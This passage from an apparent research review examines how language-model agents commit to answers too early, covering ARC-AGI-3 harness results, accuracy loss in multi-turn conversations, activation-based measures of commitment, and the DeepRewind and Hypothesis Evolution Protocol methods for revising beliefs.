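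Much of Schema's apparent advantage may come from good prompts rather than from writing a program. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort scored 62.3% in Codex and 96.7% with Schema. Rodionov's text version nearly matched Schema using the same model in Codex on the same games. It prompted the agent to write down the rules, analyze each lost attempt and, when stuck for a long time, look for evidence it might have overlooked.

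Neither the program nor the replay prevented every case of early commitment. In the game r11l, GPT-5.5 at extra high effort scored 4.8% with verification and 90.6% with text, although verification had done well on the same game at weaker settings. In another run, which Rodionov left out of the results after a server failure, the agent took 1,008 actions on a level that takes people 61. Rodionov calls this tunnel vision. These agents kept their conversation and files throughout the game, so lost memory is an unlikely explanation. A program that reproduces every recorded move can still be based on a wrong hypothesis if the agent has never made a move that would reveal the error.

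A later version added the prompt about overlooked evidence, which also asked for a new hypothesis and a different plan. The verification score with GPT-5.5 rose from 74.8% to 82.0%. But Rodionov had also made the game software faster and ran each version only once, so the prompt may not have caused the increase.

### The model and the software around it

On the semi-private games, Astra scored 62.7% without continuous memory and 98.6% with it, at the same effort. Every agent in Rodionov's main study already had continuous memory, which explains why the choice among the four versions moved the score by only 5 to 14 points. Switching from the weaker model at lower effort to the stronger one at higher effort raised the average from 34% to 73%. A harness that makes a model forget can hide much of its ability to learn a game. Once the model can remember, further structure adds less, and the quality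 of the model matters more.

The models themselves have also improved. Within nine months, the best official score without the adapter rose from 0.5% to 81.2%, in a set-up where the model still decides what to write down. Because the games are hidden, memorised solutions can't explain the improvement, but training on large numbers of similar games could. The ARC Prize Foundation believes such training happened with the two earlier ARC benchmarks.

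Claims that a particular harness improves play need more care. The Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried them on the rest. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. This shows that the model could read the screen and play the first game well with the right guidance, but that the guidance didn't carry over to the second.

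NVIDIA (2026) advertises an agent system that raises Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%, but the 30% is the official score on the semi-private games and the 100% is on the public ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost twice as high on the public games as on the semi-private ones with the same harness, so part of NVIDIA's gain may come from the public games being easier. The results for Schema and Rodionov's agents also come only from the public games, which were released before GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Rodionov hid the benchmark's name from the agents, but a model could still recognise a game from its screen.

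## Conversations and research tasks in which information arrives late

A player in ARC-AGI-3 decides when to gather more evidence, but in a conversation the user often decides, adding requirements one message at a time. A model that answers before the last requirement arrives has to guess the missing ones. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models recover from such guesses.

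The researchers took about 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks and split each into pieces. In one mathematics problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. The first piece asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later pieces give the hourly rate, the target and the melting. A model that answers before it receives the piece about melting will answer three hours. The correct answer is five hours, because melting reduces Jay's gain to 12 snowballs an hour.

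GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece of the instruction per turn, choosing whichever fit the conversation best. Nobody told the tested model that more information would follow. The conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the user ran out of pieces. As a control, the model received all the pieces as a list in one prompt. Fifteen models attempted each instruction ten times in each setting. The table shows GPT-4.1's average scores out of 100.

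| Task | Original instruction | List of pieces | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Software commands | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all models and tasks, scores were 39% lower in conversation than with the original instruction, but only about 5% lower with the list, so the rewording did little harm. Scores for the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 fell about as much as those for the others. The scoring even favoured conversations because, as Laban and colleagues note in their 2026 version, it counted the best answer in each conversation but allowed only one attempt at a single prompt.

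GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini showed no such loss when they translated a document that arrived a few sentences at a time. New sentences don't make the existing translation wrong, whereas a new requirement can change a whole program.

### Lost ability and lost reliability

To find out whether the models had become less able or just less consistent, Laban and colleagues used the ten scores S for each instruction to calculate

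aptitude = 90th percentile of S,

unreliability = 90th percentile of S − 10th percentile of S.

Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. The researchers conclude that the models mostly keep their ability but become much less reliable.

On the four tasks where an answer is either right or wrong, this result partly follows from the definitions. A model that succeeds in all ten conversations has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 0. If it succeeds in only six, its aptitude, the 90th percentile score, is still 100, but its 10th percentile score is 0, so its unreliability, the gap between the two, rises to 100. Almost any drop in the success rate short of total failure therefore counts as lost reliability.

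A new conversation about the same instruction often succeeds where the first one failed. Laban and colleagues advise users to ask the model to gather all their requirements into one message, then start a new conversation with that message, which amounts to resampling with a better prompt.

### Whether early answers cause later errors

On the programming and mathematics tasks, models scored 30.9 on average when they first gave a complete answer in the first fifth of the conversation, compared with 64.4 when they first did so in the last fifth. Laban and colleagues suggest that early answers contain assumptions about missing details, and that models fail to drop these assumptions when the user supplies the actual details. Answers also grew longer over a conversation, and even the correct programs were 27% longer than those written from a single prompt. The rules that models patched in the induction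 experiments grew in a similar way.

The timing figures don't prove that early answers cause the errors. A model may answer early on the instructions it misunderstands most. The measure may also favour late answers automatically. A conversation ends as soon as an answer is right, so if progress is measured relative to the conversation's actual length, a correct first answer always counts as late.

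Another of their experiments gives better evidence. On four tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1% in ordinary conversations and 76.6% when the user ended by restating every piece in one message. It scored 90.9% when it received the pieces as a list with no earlier conversation. The final message contained the same information as the list, so the 14-point gap between those two scores suggests that the earlier conversation lowered the score.

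In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the model's own earlier replies separately from that of the user's messages. In 2,973 finished conversations, they replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose from 55.0 to 57.7. Padding the replacements to the original length made almost no difference in a smaller sample, so shorter context doesn't explain the gain. The five models had lost between 14 and 22 points in conversation, so removing their replies recovered only a small part of the loss. Much of the rest may come from having to combine requirements scattered over several messages.

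The small average combines large effects in opposite directions. Removing the replies raised scores by 22 points for software commands but lowered them by 13 for programming, perhaps because earlier programs contained useful work. On tasks with right or wrong answers, removing the replies corrected 303 of 595 wrong answers but made 195 of 1,329 correct answers wrong. The study has no control in which the model rewrites its final answer with the replies left in place, so some of these answers might have changed anyway.

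Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone wrong. In 64% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the score, though most individual replacements changed nothing. They tried about six replacements per conversation, so some of the improvements could be due to chance.

### Newer models and other settings

Newer models still lose accuracy in conversation, though less than before. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the loss shrank from 39% to 33% when Laban's team repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onward. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Luna lost the least, at 13.7 points. Grok 4.5 scored higher than Luna with complete instructions but lost 16.4 points.

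The loss also appears when models can look up documents. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna lost an average of 5.4 points on F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer. However, whether a model shows a loss can depend on the baseline. In *SCB* (2026), a test of speech models, GPT-4o Realtime scored 76.6% in conversation, compared with 81.6% when given the pieces of the instruction as a list and 70.0% when given the original instruction.

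Real conversations may depend less on the model's earlier replies than these simulated conversations do. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that 36% of users' messages in real conversations made sense on their own. Replacing all earlier replies with one-sentence summaries often worked as well as keeping them. Laban still suspects that losses are larger in practice, because real users change their minds and the simulated users did not.

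Training can remove most of the loss, at least in small models. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained models to respond to scattered information as they already responded to the same information given in one prompt. After this training, models with 3 to 14 billion parameters reached 92% to 100% of their single-prompt performance.

### Measuring when an agent has settled

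An agent that searches for evidence can also settle on an answer early, and its final answer doesn't reveal when it did so. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for signs of this in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Llama 3.1 70B used a search tool to answer 100 questions from HotpotQA. Each step consisted of a thought, an action and its result. The measure works as follows:

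1. The agent answers the same question ten times, with some randomness in its output.
2. At a chosen step, the researchers record the activations in one layer of the model at the last token it wrote. This gives a list of 8,192 numbers for each run.
3. They compare the lists u and v from each pair of runs by their cosine similarity, (u · v)/(|u||v|), which is 1 if the lists are proportional to each other.
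4. They average the similarity over all 45 pairs. A high average means that the runs have reached similar internal states.
5. When the runs are finished, they measure how much the runs varied by dividing the standard deviation of the number of steps by its average.

At the fourth step, runs varied less on questions with more similar activations (correlation −0.35). Two other models showed the same pattern, and Llama's correlation reached −0.83 at the third step on another set of questions.

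Similar activations may only mean that the runs found the same documents. The similarity of the retrieved text predicted the variation better (−0.63), and accounting for it removed the link between activations and variation. That link was also absent on the harder half of the questions. The measure also did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, since average similarity was 0.90 for questions the agent usually got right and 0.93 for those it consistently got wrong.

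Mehta and Datta state that their design "does not observe one run changing its mind". It compares separate runs, so it can't show when the model stopped considering alternatives within a single run, or whether it would have accepted a correction. Ten runs in which the model had read the same decisive document could look just as committed as ten in which it had made the same mistaken assumption.

They also tested the effect of commitment by telling an agent, after its third step, to choose a strategy and not change it. Its runs varied 28% less than with neutral text of the same length, but accuracy was almost the same, at 90.8% and 90.2%. The agent still missed all four questions that it had consistently got wrong without any added text.

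### Withdrawing what depends on a failed assumption

When an early assumption fails, an agent has to identify which of its later conclusions relied on it. *DEEPREWIND* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) adds a record of these dependencies to Open Deep Research, an agent that writes reports from web searches. The record is a graph that links sources and evidence to claims, hypotheses, assumptions, plans and draft passages.

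Before the agent commits to a conclusion, GPT-4o predicts the effects. The software scores three risks from 0 to 1: how far the commitment would narrow the competing hypotheses (κ), how much contrary evidence it would suppress (λ) and how costly it would be to undo (γ). With c as the estimated chance that later research would expose a mistake, the software blocks the commitment if

(κ + λ + γ)/3 × (1 − c) > 0.35.

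With c at its default of 0.5, the average of the three risks must exceed 0.7. The software also blocks claims with substantial evidence on both sides and a probability near one half.

If the agent commits to a claim, the software keeps checking new evidence. When strong contrary evidence arrives and the claim's estimated probability falls below 0.5, the software withdraws the commitment and any justification that served only that commitment. It marks dependent plans and drafts as out of date, but keeps findings with independent support.

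In the paper's worked example, the agent compares nuclear power with renewables and storage for a net-zero electricity grid. The record gives the renewables hypothesis a probability of 0.62 and a mixed system including nuclear 0.38. The agent is about to make renewables the main conclusion, and a draft passage already uses that conclusion. DeepRewind recommends waiting and searching for evidence about extreme weather and long-duration storage.

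The agent therefore never makes the commitment, and the paper describes the rollback only hypothetically. The software would withdraw the conclusion and mark the draft passage as out of date, but keep the evidence on costs and reliability, the claims it supports and the rival hypothesis. This works only if the record is complete, and Abaskohi and colleagues found that a missing link could leave an outdated passage in place.

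The table compares versions of the system using GPT-4o. It shows the percentage of reference findings that their reports recovered on one benchmark, and the percentage of commitments that later evidence invalidated.

| Version | Findings recovered | Commitments invalidated |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 16.2 | 31.7 |
| Record only | 16.3 | 31.5 |
| Record and predictions, no intervention | 16.5 | 30.9 |
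| Withdrawal without blocking | 17.8 | 31.2 |
| Blocking without withdrawal | 19.0 | 14.5 |
| Blocking and withdrawal | 19.6 | 13.1 |

Preventing commitments helped more than withdrawing them afterwards. Across four models and two benchmarks, the full system recovered 3.6 percentage points more findings than the original agent, and a larger share of what it reported was correct. The figures for invalidated commitments are less convincing, because contrary evidence counts only if the agent finds it, so an agent that stopped looking for such evidence would score well.

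Abaskohi and colleagues also varied the agent's first hypothesis. GPT-4o ranked five competing answers by plausibility, and the agent started from either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked. The original agent recovered 17.5% of the findings when it started from the highest-ranked answer and 12.9% when it started from the lowest-ranked. With DeepRewind, the figures were 20.5% and 17.9%, so a poor first hypothesis still lowered the result, but by 2.6 percentage points instead of 4.6.

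### Whether recording beliefs improves conclusions

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) proposes a stricter record, the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. The agent registers each hypothesis with a probability and can change that probability only by attaching evidence. It can mark a hypothesis as supported only at 0.8 or above and as refuted only at 0.2 or below.

The researchers gave GPT-5.5 agents materials-science problems, such as explaining which crystal structures a fixed simulation model favors for a family of compounds. They compared three runs that used the protocol with three runs of an agent that made a plan, carried it out and replanned. The planning agent spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. It went from hypotheses to tests to evidence, then to more hypotheses or tests, without stating how the evidence had changed its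 confidence.

Takahara and Mizoguchi's way of counting steps favours the protocol. Under the protocol, attaching evidence that changes a probability automatically counts as a belief update. The planning agent had no tool for this, so a language model had to classify its free text. A count of zero shows that the agent never stated an update, but the evidence may still have affected its conclusions. However, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, which they cite, gives other grounds for concern. It found that agents ignored evidence in about two-thirds of traces and revised refuted beliefs only about a quarter of the time.

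The protocol makes revisions easy to follow. In one run, the agent gave an explanation based on electronic effects a probability of 0.50, then lowered it to 0.14 after tests. A refined version of the explanation started at 0.58 and fell to 0.18, and the agent then turned to other explanations. But every hypothesis that started above 0.7 was supported in the end. The agent may have judged these well or may not have tested them severely enough. It also sets its own probabilities and decides whether its evidence is trustworthy, so a complete record can still contain bad judgements.

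Takahara and Mizoguchi did not compare how accurate the two agents' conclusions were. The agent with the protocol checked its final rules by predicting the structures of compounds it had not yet examined, but they report no such check for the planning agent. The study therefore shows that the protocol made beliefs easier to trace, but not that it made them more accurate.

DeepRewind's comparison is the closest evidence on this question. Keeping a record without acting on it raised the share of findings recovered by only 0.1 points. Most of the improvement came when the software used the record to block or withdraw commitments. However, the agent that only kept a record did not have to use it, while the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol requires an agent to attach evidence before it can reach a verdict. This requirement could improve an agent's conclusions even if passive recording does not.
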